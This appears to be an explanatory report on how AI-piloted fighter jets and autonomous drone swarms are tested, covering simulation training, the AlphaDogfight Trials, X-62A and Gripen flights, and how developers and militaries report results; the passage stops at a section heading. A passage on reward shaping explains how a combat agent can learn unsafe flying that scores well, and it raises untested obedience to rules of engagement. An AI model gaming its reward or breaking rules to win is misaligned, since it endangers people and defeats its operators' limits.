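# AI-piloted fighter jets and autonomous drone swarms: what the tests show about reliability and escalation

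## What is being tested and what counts as evidence

Autonomous combat aircraft are military aircraft that software flies or directs for part or all of a mission. Some are fighter jets, either crewed aircraft adapted so a computer can fly them or uncrewed jets with no cockpit. Others are small drones that work in groups. Armed forces in the United States, Sweden, Britain, Russia and China are testing one or both types. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It intends to field about 1,000 of them, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

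AI-piloted fighter jets and autonomous drone swarms might fail, and they might start or widen a conflict nobody intended. How serious these risks are depends on what the aircraft can do, and most of what the public knows about that comes from tests.

The first autopilots date from the early 1910s, as Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force's test pilot school, pointed out to Prince in *The AI Test Force*. Those systems follow rules that an engineer wrote, like the cruise control in a car. Valpiani compared air combat to driving through New York traffic, where nobody could write down all the rules in advance. Many of the newer AI agents (an AI agent here means the software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres or tactics) therefore learn by trial and error over many simulated flights, a method called reinforcement learning. Learned software is less predictable, and Valpiani said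 testers can give it the same task twice and potentially get two completely different outcomes. One good flight is therefore weaker evidence about the next flight than it would be for an ordinary autopilot.

### The layers of an autonomous aircraft

The bottom layer is the flight control software, which keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands from a person or from other software. The layer above it, mission autonomy, decides where to fly, whom to follow and which tactic to use within an assigned task. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use CCAs, called this upper layer "essentially the pilot in the seat". When a human operator orders a take-off, the mission autonomy works the flight control software roughly as a pilot works the stick and throttle. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot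 Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* described an October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot sent broader tactical instructions to an uncrewed YFQ-44A, a jet built by Anduril, and the jet's own software worked out the manoeuvres.

The US Air Force buys the layers separately. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how they connect so that any approved mission autonomy can run on any approved airframe. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's software to another's mid-flight. Six companies now hold contracts to supply mission autonomy, and the Air Force plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027.

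A test result applies to one airframe running one version of one company's software, and versions change fast. Shield AI, one of the suppliers, expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. A flight in October may therefore provide little evidence about the software in the same jet in December.

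Weapon release is a further layer, made up of the decision to shoot and the steps that get a missile off the aircraft and towards its target. The U.S. Air Force addresses both in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, where it promises that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White, who oversees the programme, adds that the jets can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if a person approves each shot and software does the rest. But how much the pilot actually decides depends on how wide the parameters can be. For example, a pilot who authorises fire on anything hostile in an area for the next ten minutes decides much less than one who orders an immediate shot at a specific aircraft. The Air Force did not define the limits of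 these parameters.

"AI-controlled" can describe very different arrangements. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* describes a test at a Florida range in which an operator picked three targets for three drones carrying real warheads, and software from the company Auterion handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final dive. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) reports that an AI agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, both manoeuvred a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic in 2025 and issued fire commands against another Gripen. The second Gripen had a pilot in it, so these were commands in an exercise, with no lethal effect. Centaur took on more of the fight than Auterion's software, which left the choice of target to a person.

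### Where the human sits, and how far away the enemy is

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. Writers often confuse the two. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have modified F-16s under a programme called VENOM, and DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one in flight. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) called the tests "human-on-the-loop", while ExecutiveGov called them "human-in-the-loop". The pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can take back control with a switch, but does not approve each turn, so "on the loop" describes the flying better. The label is useful only when it refers to a particular action, because a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) could have a person on the loop for its manoeuvres and in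 the loop for its missiles.

Distance also matters, because close and long-range combat pose different kinds of problems. Combat within visual range is close-in dogfighting. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* defined combat beyond visual range as combat too far away for pilots to see the opposing aircraft directly. By September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described longer-range combat as the next step. Dogfighting depends largely on geometry and aircraft handling from second to second. At long range the opponent appears as a sensor track, which may be faint or mistaken, so the task also includes identifying it.

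"Beyond visual range" can refer to different distances. When a US Navy official spoke in early 2026 of flying an autonomous aircraft "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator", the distance was between the aircraft and its own controller, not between the aircraft and an opponent.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A swarm is several drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves under a group command. In *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), the US Congress's audit office, GAO, set the minimum at three drones and put the upper end in the thousands. GAO's category is broad enough to count an aerial light display as a very simple swarm. It includes drones that follow preprogrammed paths, drones that a ground station or a single lead drone controls, and drones that use shared information to coordinate decisions among themselves.

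A drone light show does not count as a swarm for military purposes. Skybrush, which makes software for such shows, explains that each drone flies its own preprogrammed path and does not communicate with the others. An operator can intervene, but the drones do not react to each other. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* requires each drone in a military swarm to share information, adapt to losses and take part in decisions, with no single point of failure.

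A swarm differs from other groups of drones in how it responds to losing one. In a swarm, another drone takes over the lost drone's share of the work. In a light show, the loss leaves a gap in the picture. If fifty pilots are each flying one drone, the other forty-nine carry on as before. Groups that depend on one ground station fall in between, because they can reassign tasks until an enemy jams the station.

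The number of drones is therefore a poor guide to whether they form a swarm. A thousand drones in a stadium light show do not qualify. Russia's Foundation for Advanced Research Projects announced a trial of three drones that may qualify. They found an armoured vehicle on a range and carried out a mock strike, according to News.ru's *Российские специалисты научили БПЛА работать в «стае»*, which relayed the news from the state agency TASS. The announcement does not make clear whether the three divided the work or merely flew at the same time. In a release from Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, on an eight-drone system now with the British Army, Brigadier Kieran Sheldon defined true swarms more specifically, as robots "that are commanded as collaborative groups".

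UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, stressed that human decision makers ultimately direct robotic swarms, whatever form their commands take. The Pentagon is now running a prize competition for software that would let one person command a mixed fleet by voice, text or touch. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* put the prize money at up to $100 million.

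### The ladder of tests

Tests differ mostly in how much of the situation is real.

Testing starts in pure simulation. According to MilitarySpot, the agents for the VENOM F-16s began there in 2024, with one-on-one and later two-on-two fights, both within and beyond visual range, all run faster than real time. Researchers can run thousands of simulated fights without losing an aircraft, which is enough to measure how often an agent wins, but the results hold only for the conditions modelled.

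Next, engineers run the agent on the real aircraft's computers on the ground while a simulator mimics flight. This step exposes mundane faults that ruin flights, such as a slow processor or a late signal. Integration and ground tests took three months for one recent set of agents on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test AI, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

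In the next stage, a real aircraft flies against a simulated opponent. A former F-16 pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that differences in humidity and wind make moving from simulation to the physical world very difficult. Engineers call the resulting difference in performance the sim-to-real gap. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a US Navy test of this kind in December 2025, in which two uncrewed BQM-177A jets, directed by a simulated F/A-18, defended patrol areas against two simulated aircraft. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* gives the engineers' reason for simulating the opponent, which is a good one. A test should isolate one problem by holding everything else constant, though the result is then evidence only about that problem.

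Flying against a real opponent adds a human pilot who can act unexpectedly and the risk of a collision. It doesn't necessarily test real sensing, because test teams can give the agent clean data on the other aircraft's position. The X-62A flights that Lockheed Martin announced in August 2026 did test it: an infrared sensor on the aircraft tracked a real T-38 jet and passed its noisy data to the AI agent. These flights still didn't test the agent against an enemy, because the opponent was a colleague who wanted everyone to land safely.

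Tests with live weapons also involve the physics of release and the link between aircraft and missile, but the term "live-fire" can be misleading. In July 2026 the Air Force announced the first CCA "live-fire" test, in which a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, and a spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). The second CCA, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired a missile in November, also at a digital target (Indian Defense News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*, 2026). Both tests used a more realistic weapon than the Gripen flights but a less realistic opponent.

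Only combat tests these systems against a real enemy, one who has studied them beforehand and who jams, hides and uses decoys. It is also the least controlled test, because nobody fixes the conditions and each side chooses which footage to release.

Because tests mix real and simulated elements, a single grade for each test is misleading. It is more useful to ask separately whether the aircraft, opponent, sensor data and weapon were real.

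### The main programmes

| Country | System | Stage reached by late 2026 | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | X-62A VISTA | AI agent flies against a real aircraft using a live sensor; safety pilot aboard | Lockheed Martin |
| United States | VENOM F-16s | AI agent in control in flight; pilot aboard | DARPA |
| United States | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A (CCA) | Production contracts; missile shots at digital targets | U.S. Air Force, Indian Defense News |
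| United States | BQM-177A with Hivemind software | Two real uncrewed jets against simulated aircraft | NAVAIR |
| United States | Auterion drone swarm | Live warheads against targets on a range | Kiến Thức |
| United States | Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Competition under way, with live testing | ExecutiveGov |
| Sweden | Gripen E with Helsing's agent, later Saab's own | Flights beyond visual range, Helsing's against a real crewed jet | Taylor, Airforce Technology |
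| United Kingdom | Swarm Capability Test Bed | Army field trials with eight drones | Dstl |
| Russia | Three-drone strike swarm | Range trial with a mock strike | News.ru |

### Who publishes the evidence

Most of the accounts in the table originate with people who want the programme to succeed. The accounts may still be true, but this interest affects what they leave out.

When armed forces announce a test milestone, they give the date, the aircraft and a general's approving comments. They rarely say how many attempts they made or how often a safety pilot (the human in the cockpit who can take back control) had to step in. After the first CCA flights using third-party mission autonomy software in February 2026, the Air Force said both software packages "performed as expected" but did not publicly say what it had expected. The Pentagon plans to publish results from the Orchestrator competition,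 but only after it ends.

Manufacturers give more numbers, but selectively. Swarm Aero (2026), which makes drone command software, reported "100% live-fire target hits" at a US Navy event and disclosed that this meant three out of three. A weapon that misses half the time would get the same result in one of every eight such tests, on average. Lockheed Martin reported 27 intercepts over eight X-62A flights but gave no count of failed attempts. Shield AI announced in October 2026 that CCAs had flown in formation under its software, but did not say how many aircraft or which models.

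State media provide even less evidence. The Russian announcement gives the drones' payload and calls the trial a success, but includes no information about failed runs. Foreign readers learn about China's trials largely through state television, where editors select the footage and no one publishes the rest.

Reporters sometimes get a detail that changes how a test should be interpreted. For example, the Air Force's statement on the July missile test used the word "inert" only for earlier flights, and Stassis learned from a spokesperson that the missile in the July test was inert. But much trade coverage reworks press releases, so ten articles about a flight may all rely on the same source.

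Auditors and official testers can see records that outsiders cannot, but their findings can be secret or come late. The Air Force's independent test centre observed a YFQ-44A exercise in July 2026 and collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), but the announcement included no findings. Problems often become public only after a programme has ended. The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones and dissolved it in late 2025. Commentary in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* later described drones with persistent technical faults, and candidate systems that turned out to be unfinished or to exist only as concepts.

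Academics are the most likely to publish win rates, failed runs and enough of the method for someone else to repeat it. But they mostly work in simulation or with small drones in controlled spaces, so the best-documented results tend to come from less realistic tests.

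## Simulated air combat: how AI pilots are trained and what their wins mean

An AI fighter pilot starts as a neural network that cannot fly, and it may train over billions of simulated fights. Nearly all published win rates for AI pilots come from simulators. How much these rates mean depends on how the training works and what the simulator leaves out.

### What the agent receives, does and aims for

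Training runs as a loop. The simulator gives the agent a *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation. The agent responds with an *action*, the simulator calculates what happens next, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the rewards.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a contest between simulated F-16s. The agent's inputs included its own position, speed, orientation, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health, all without sensor noise. It issued stick, rudder and throttle commands 50 times per simulated second.

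A good move early in a dogfight may only pay off much later, so the agent has to look beyond the next reward. It learns to maximise the *expected return*, which Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, defined in the standard way:

expected return = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E means the average over many fights flown with the same policy. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

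Small changes in γ greatly affect how much later rewards count. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for a drone that makes 50 decisions a second. This increased the weight of a reward five seconds away from about 8% of its full value to about 78%. At the lower setting, training gives little reward for setting up an attack in advance.

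### How a bad reward teaches unsafe flying

An AI pilot rewarded only for winning dogfights would have almost nothing to learn from at first, because a beginner almost never wins. Developers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024, *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*). Lockheed Martin's agent earned points for getting behind its opponent and for pointing its nose at the opponent from within gun range, and lost points for flying too low or overshooting.

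The agent maximises the weighted sum of these points, whatever the developers had in mind when they chose the weights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warned in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that shaping is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour. Suppose, for example, that an opponent dives towards the ground, and the agent can either follow it down or break off.

| Event | Points | Following it down | Breaking off |
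|---|---|---|---|
| Each second with the opponent in the gunsight | +10 | 6 seconds: +60 | 2 seconds: +20 |
| Each second below the minimum altitude | −1 | 8 seconds: −8 | 0 |
| Crash | −100 | 1 chance in 10: −10 on average | 0 |
| **Expected total** | | **+42** | **+20** |

With these weights, the agent learns to follow and flies into the ground one time in ten. It does this because diving earns the best score on average, not because of a malfunction. Breaking off scores better only when the crash penalty exceeds 320 points. If the penalty is very large, however, an agent may score best by staying out of the fight.

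Real developers run into similar trouble. Van Hamersveld and colleagues first tried to prevent stalls by ending the simulated flight whenever the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Many flights ended early and the agent did not learn to avoid stalling, so they added a penalty that began before the angle reached the limit. They also made the reward for hitting the target shrink with time, because otherwise the agent might have earned more by loitering near the target and collecting smaller rewards.

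### Opponents and layers

An agent that trains against a single opponent may learn tricks that work only on that opponent. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials for DARPA, built practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. The hardest had learned by *self-play*, in which an agent fights earlier copies of itself. Once a new version won often enough, APL's software froze a copy, added it to the pool of opponents and started training the next version. The software picked stronger opponents more often, so the practice stayed difficult.

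Self-play needs no human pilots and can run continuously. However, every opponent comes from the same training process, and a human or a foreign air force might use tactics that none of them tried. Developers partly address this by varying the opponents. Heron Systems, a small American company, trained its agent against 102 others with different rewards and network designs.

Developers also split the work into layers. Lockheed Martin's agent had three learned policies, one for gaining position and two for shooting, and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. The developers had trained the first three to stay away from the ground, but they also penalized the fourth for low altitude, because switching between the three could still bring the aircraft too low.

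Another approach puts a learned tactical policy above a conventional controller. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a simulator for combat beyond visual range, the policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire. A controller designed for that type of aircraft then moves the control surfaces. The agent can therefore learn tactics without first learning to keep the aircraft level.

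### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether agents could learn close-in dogfighting at all. It selected eight teams, the smallest a four-person firm, and gave them less than a year to prepare. At the first trial the agents struggled just to fly. By the final, in August 2020, Heron's agent was beating nearly every opponent. It defeated Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4, and recorded 213 kills and 16 deaths against all the other agents, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

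Heron's agent then fought five simulated dogfights against an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the jet. The agent won all five, and Banger never fired a shot.

The agent had large advantages, several of which Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* described at the time. It always had complete and exact information about Banger's aircraft, while Banger had to follow the fight through a virtual-reality headset. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a narrow cone extending from its opponent's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away; no bullets were simulated. The damage rate was (3,000 − d)/2,500 per second, where d was the distance in feet. The agent's exact information and fine control were close to ideal for keeping a target inside that cone.

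The simulation also left out the safety rules of training flights, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or fire their guns from nearly head-on. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits, but Banger had spent years learning to follow them. He said he might be uncomfortable flying into a position where he could hit something, and that the AI would exploit that. Heron's agent won mostly with head-on shots as the two aircraft first met. The rules would not apply in a war, so ignoring them is partly a real advantage. But a real head-on pass can end in a collision that destroys both aircraft, a danger that neither side faced in the simulator.

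Some conditions favoured the human pilot. He had watched the earlier fights and, unlike the agent, could adapt between rounds. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often lost by flying too low. Heron had worked on that weakness, and the pilot survived longer but still lost.

Pope and colleagues reported that Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. Since it matched the champion's perfect score, the favorable conditions both agents had probably explain much of the result. Five fights are also very few. An agent that wins only 55% of the time would win five in a row about once in twenty attempts.

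In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment". In other words, an agent given perfect information could already out-aim an expert. The trials did not test whether it could find or identify an opponent, or avoid a collision. Johns Hopkins APL announced that the programme the trials prepared for went on to fly AI agents in a real F-16, including one flight in May 2024 with the Secretary of the Air Force aboard.

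### Newer simulations

In an August 2026 study, Sun and Tan tested whether tactics learned in one aircraft work in another. They trained a policy only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly five types of aircraft without further training. It fought the same rule-based opponent one-on-one, 960 times per aircraft and setting.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller | Wins with the F-16's controller |
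|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| **Average of the four unseen aircraft** | **45.5%** | **13.2%** |

The most striking result is in the F-22 row, where the same policy won four fights in five with the right controller and none with the wrong one. A win rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of policy, controller and aircraft, and changing one of them can sharply reduce it.

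The 45.5% average is harder to interpret. The simulator allows draws, and Sun and Tan published only wins, so the policy may have won more fights than it lost. The quality of the aircraft also affects the average. A hand-written policy flown for comparison also did best in the F-22, winning 44% of its fights there and less than 12% in each of the other three unseen types.

The simulator chose the target and the weapon whenever the policy decided to fire, so the results provide no evidence about whether an agent would shoot at the right aircraft. Sun and Tan also acknowledged that their models of electronic warfare, weather, communications and countermeasures are incomplete. These are among the main difficulties of long-range combat.

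Selmonaj and colleagues, who work at a Swiss AI institute and the Swiss defence procurement agency, trained teams of agents. Each agent had policies for attacking, getting behind an enemy and fleeing, and a "commander" policy that chose between them. In ten-against-ten fights, agents with a commander won 80% of the time. Their enemies chose among the same three behaviours at random, with fixed probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, however the fight was going. The win rate therefore shows that choosing a tactic to fit the situation beats choosing at random, which is a fairly easy test to pass.

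Selmonaj and colleagues' more unusual contribution was a link to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use. People can now sit in a mock cockpit and fly with or against the trained agents. The team published no scores from such fights, but they plan to collect data and ask real pilots for feedback. Fighting people could expose the agents to opponents that didn't come from their own training, which is the main thing self-play lacks.

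### From the simulator to a real aircraft

The sim-to-real gap has several causes. The simulated aircraft never handles exactly like the real one. Sensors are another problem: Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, noted that agents on the X-62A test jet received the opponent's data directly, in a list of perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits per second. Radar can misjudge range and speed, warning receivers can report threats that are not there, and infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky. (The X-62A has since flown with a live infrared sensor.)

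The computer an agent runs on can also affect whether it wins. When Pope and colleagues moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated until some wins turned into losses. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

Developers usually address the gap with *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulator from one run to the next. The simulated aircraft might be slightly heavier in one run and produce less lift in another. A policy that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real aircraft. But because it has to work for many versions, the policy is also more cautious and rarely the best one for any of them. Randomisation also helps only with differences that the developers thought to vary.

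In a study from October 2026, Van Hamersveld and colleagues built a propeller drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan to intercept other drones using one cheap camera. A neural network moved the control surfaces and throttle, with no autopilot in between. During training, they gradually varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30% and simulated camera noise, delays and periods when the camera lost the target.

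The first flights went badly. The detection software had trouble detecting a thin wing from behind, and the operators found it hard to keep the target in view while handing over control. When an attempt failed, nobody could tell whether the camera or the policy was at fault. The network also received flight data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had been trained with updates 40 to 50 times a second. Another input, the time since the engagement began, rose during flight to values that had never occurred in training.

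The researchers removed the clock and matched the data rate to the one used in training. To separate the two possible causes, they drew a virtual target onto the camera image. The interceptor flew through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and hit a moving one in four of eight. It then succeeded in three of six attempts against a real drone that was trying to evade it.

These three successes are less clear-cut than the simulated ones, which required coming within 3 metres of the target. During the flights, the pilots took over to prevent a collision and the target's flight log was corrupted, so the team had to measure the distances from video. They were about 3, 6 and 8 metres in the frames measured, though the aircraft probably passed closer. Even if all three count as successes, three out of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The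 result also reflects a favourable case, since the team trained more than 120 policies and reported on the one that worked in flight.

In one failure, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators had also mistaken for the target. The training had included many ways to lose a target but no false targets.

After the flights, the team found a bug in the training physics that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still worked in the air, which is decent evidence that randomised training can make up for some large errors in the simulation.

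The policy constantly swung the rudder back and forth, even though its reward penalised abrupt control movements. The simulator correctly predicted that this would happen in flight, but the team could not explain why it did. The swings shrank as the estimated distance to the target fell. The team considered whether the policy was measuring distance, widening its view, slowing itself down or compensating for the bug, but their tests supported none of these. Handing the rudder to a conventional controller made little difference to the success rate.

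### What a win rate can and cannot show

The simulator's designers decide what counts as a win. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), two aircraft fight two others for up to 15 minutes. If both sides still have aircraft at the end, the side with more survivors wins, so a team can win after losing one of its own jets. An aircraft that touches the edge of the map counts as destroyed, so a team can also win because an opponent reached a boundary that would not exist in real flight.

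A win rate also doesn't show how often an agent loses, because some fights end in draws. Before the AlphaDogfight final, Lockheed Martin's agent fought 300 test fights against three of its developers' other agents. It won 191 (64%), lost 57 and drew the rest. An air force might care more about losing a jet in nearly one fight in five than about the win rate.

Running more simulated fights reduces only the random error in the measured win rate. With 960 fights, a win rate near 50% is accurate to within about three percentage points, but only for that simulator and that opponent.

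Simulation is much better at comparing controllers under identical conditions and at finding weaknesses cheaply. Van Hamersveld and colleagues found that their policy beat two conventional guidance methods in most simulated conditions, but against fast targets it scored 70% to the simpler method's 92%. It also intercepted 83% of targets when it started behind them but only 47% when it approached at 45 degrees. Flight tests would have needed hundreds of attempts to establish this. Such a weakness is worth taking seriously before anyone flies, although the turning bug showed that a simulator can also be harder than reality.

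## Flights with an AI agent in control and a safety pilot aboard

Simulators can't show for certain how an AI agent will behave in a real jet. To find out without losing the jet, testers can let the agent fly with a safety pilot aboard. The US Air Force has tested learned agents this way since December 2022, and Saab, the Swedish company that builds the Gripen fighter, has done so since at least May 2025.

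When the safety pilot takes over, the test can't show whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Test teams also choose set-ups that leave the pilot time to react, so the most dangerous situations get the least testing. The number of takeovers would still be one of the most useful figures a test team could publish, since many takeovers would mark a moment when a trained pilot stopped trusting the agent.

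### The first dogfights in the air

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which followed the AlphaDogfight Trials, put learned agents in control of the X-62A between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counted 21 test flights. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The software flown in September therefore differed a good deal from that flown in December, so a single success rate for all 21 flights would make little sense.

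The agents first flew against a crewed opponent in September 2023, when the X-62A faced an F-16. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacks, then nose-to-nose passes, in which the distance between the jets shrinks fastest. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, which seems likely for two F-16s flying at each other, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. If a safety pilot had needed half a second to react, the jets would have closed more than 40% of the distance in that time. They still stayed well outside the 500-foot minimum in the training rules.

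No safety pilot had to disengage the agent during these dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without alarming the people aboard. But Kohler made the claim only about the dogfights. Most of the programme ran before them, with less mature software, and the Air Force did not say how many times safety pilots took over in that period.

Officials also reported no breach of the training rules, which forbid the head-on shots that the AlphaDogfight winner had relied on. The Pentagon said the team had developed new ways to train agents to follow those rules, avoid collisions and shoot only with a clear line of fire, and to test whether they do. It described this work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", which are mathematical proofs that software always stays within stated limits. The evidence that the agents follow the rules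 therefore comes from tests, and covers only the situations tested.

The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who won. A few months earlier, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing on crewed against uncrewed combat, and it is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulations. He attributed the agent's advantage to speed, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and the AI takes a microsecond. A microsecond is an exaggeration for a real jet, but an agent that issues 50 commands a second, as Lockheed Martin's did in the AlphaDogfight Trials, still acts perhaps ten times as fast as a person, which is a large advantage in a dogfight.

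The score may be missing simply because the team mainly wanted to learn how to test autonomous AI safely. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the team could start testing autonomous AI in the air. But Kendall said that the programme's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with the CCA programme, which will cost billions of dollars, so the results matter to anyone judging that decision.

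In May 2024 Kendall flew aboard the X-62A. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the X-62A manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet. The demonstration showed how much officials trusted the aircraft but added little evidence about how well the agent fought.

### Who flew the Gripen?

The X-62A dogfights took place within visual range. Saab and the German company Helsing later tested the Centaur agent at longer range in three Gripen E flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025.

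Press accounts of Centaur's flights on the Gripen E disagree. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) says the companies conducted the first two flights "via a simulator", and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If so, the pilot could have softened or ignored a bad command, and the flights would have revealed much less about how the agent handles a jet than if it had controlled the aircraft directly.

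According to the companies' own statements, the agent flew the aircraft, while the pilot decided whether to act on its cues to fire missiles. Saab (2025) announced three flights with the agent aboard, during which the Gripen E "gave control to Centaur". Helsing (2025) described Centaur as having "full machine control" once the pilot switched it on, with a safety pilot able to take back control at any time. Both companies also said that Centaur gave the pilot cues to fire. Shephard may have assumed that Centaur only gave the pilot cues for flying too.

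It is less clear whether the opponents on the first two flights were real or simulated. Saab mentioned a real opponent, a crewed Gripen D, only for the third flight, on 3 June. Helsing mentioned a second crewed Gripen but did not specify which flights involved it. The first two were most likely real flights against simulated opponents, which would also explain where the word "simulator" came from, but neither company said so explicitly.

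On the third flight the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle at which the jets approached each other. Centaur tracked its opponent with data from the Gripen's own sensors. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reported that an early-warning radar aircraft also supplied both sides with targeting data and command information. The weapons were simulated.

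In some runs the team switched off the command data to see whether Centaur could work without it. This is a mild version of what an enemy would attempt, because software can easily detect when data stops. Jamming can be harder to handle because it can leave an agent with data that looks normal but is wrong.

Felstead (2025) reported in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* that the agent also takes into account factors such as the mission plan and the rules of engagement, which set out when a pilot may use force. The companies did not publish any test of whether Centaur obeyed those rules when breaking them would help it win. Such a test would be useful because an agent that learned by fighting itself has probably had far more practice at winning than at holding fire.

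The work went quickly. Integration began in earnest in April 2025, and the Gripen took off with the agent eight weeks later. Helsing estimated that Centaur had gained the equivalent of 50 pilot-years of flying in a few hours of simulation. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, stressed that the aircraft was a standard Gripen E and could fly in civil airspace, whereas the X-62A is a one-off experimental jet. (AIN later called the Gripen a trials aircraft, so his point is about how it was built, not what it was doing.)

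Saab could do this because the Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from the flight control software that keeps the jet stable. A bug in the agent should not corrupt the flight control software. But the separation doesn't prevent bad tactical decisions, because the agent still sends manoeuvre commands to the flight control software.

Neither Saab nor Helsing published a win rate. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with Centaur and said afterwards that it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an AI-supported jet. He thought some pilots still had a chance but expected that to change fast. Wandt is well placed to judge, but Saab holds a 5% stake in Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. His remark is also consistent with Centaur winning either most of its engagements or only some of them.

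Saab planned more Centaur flights for the rest of 2025. Peter Nilsson, its head of advanced programmes, also raised the possibility of two AI-enabled Gripens fighting two crewed jets in simulation. Neither company seems to have published results from these later tests.

### Saab's own agents

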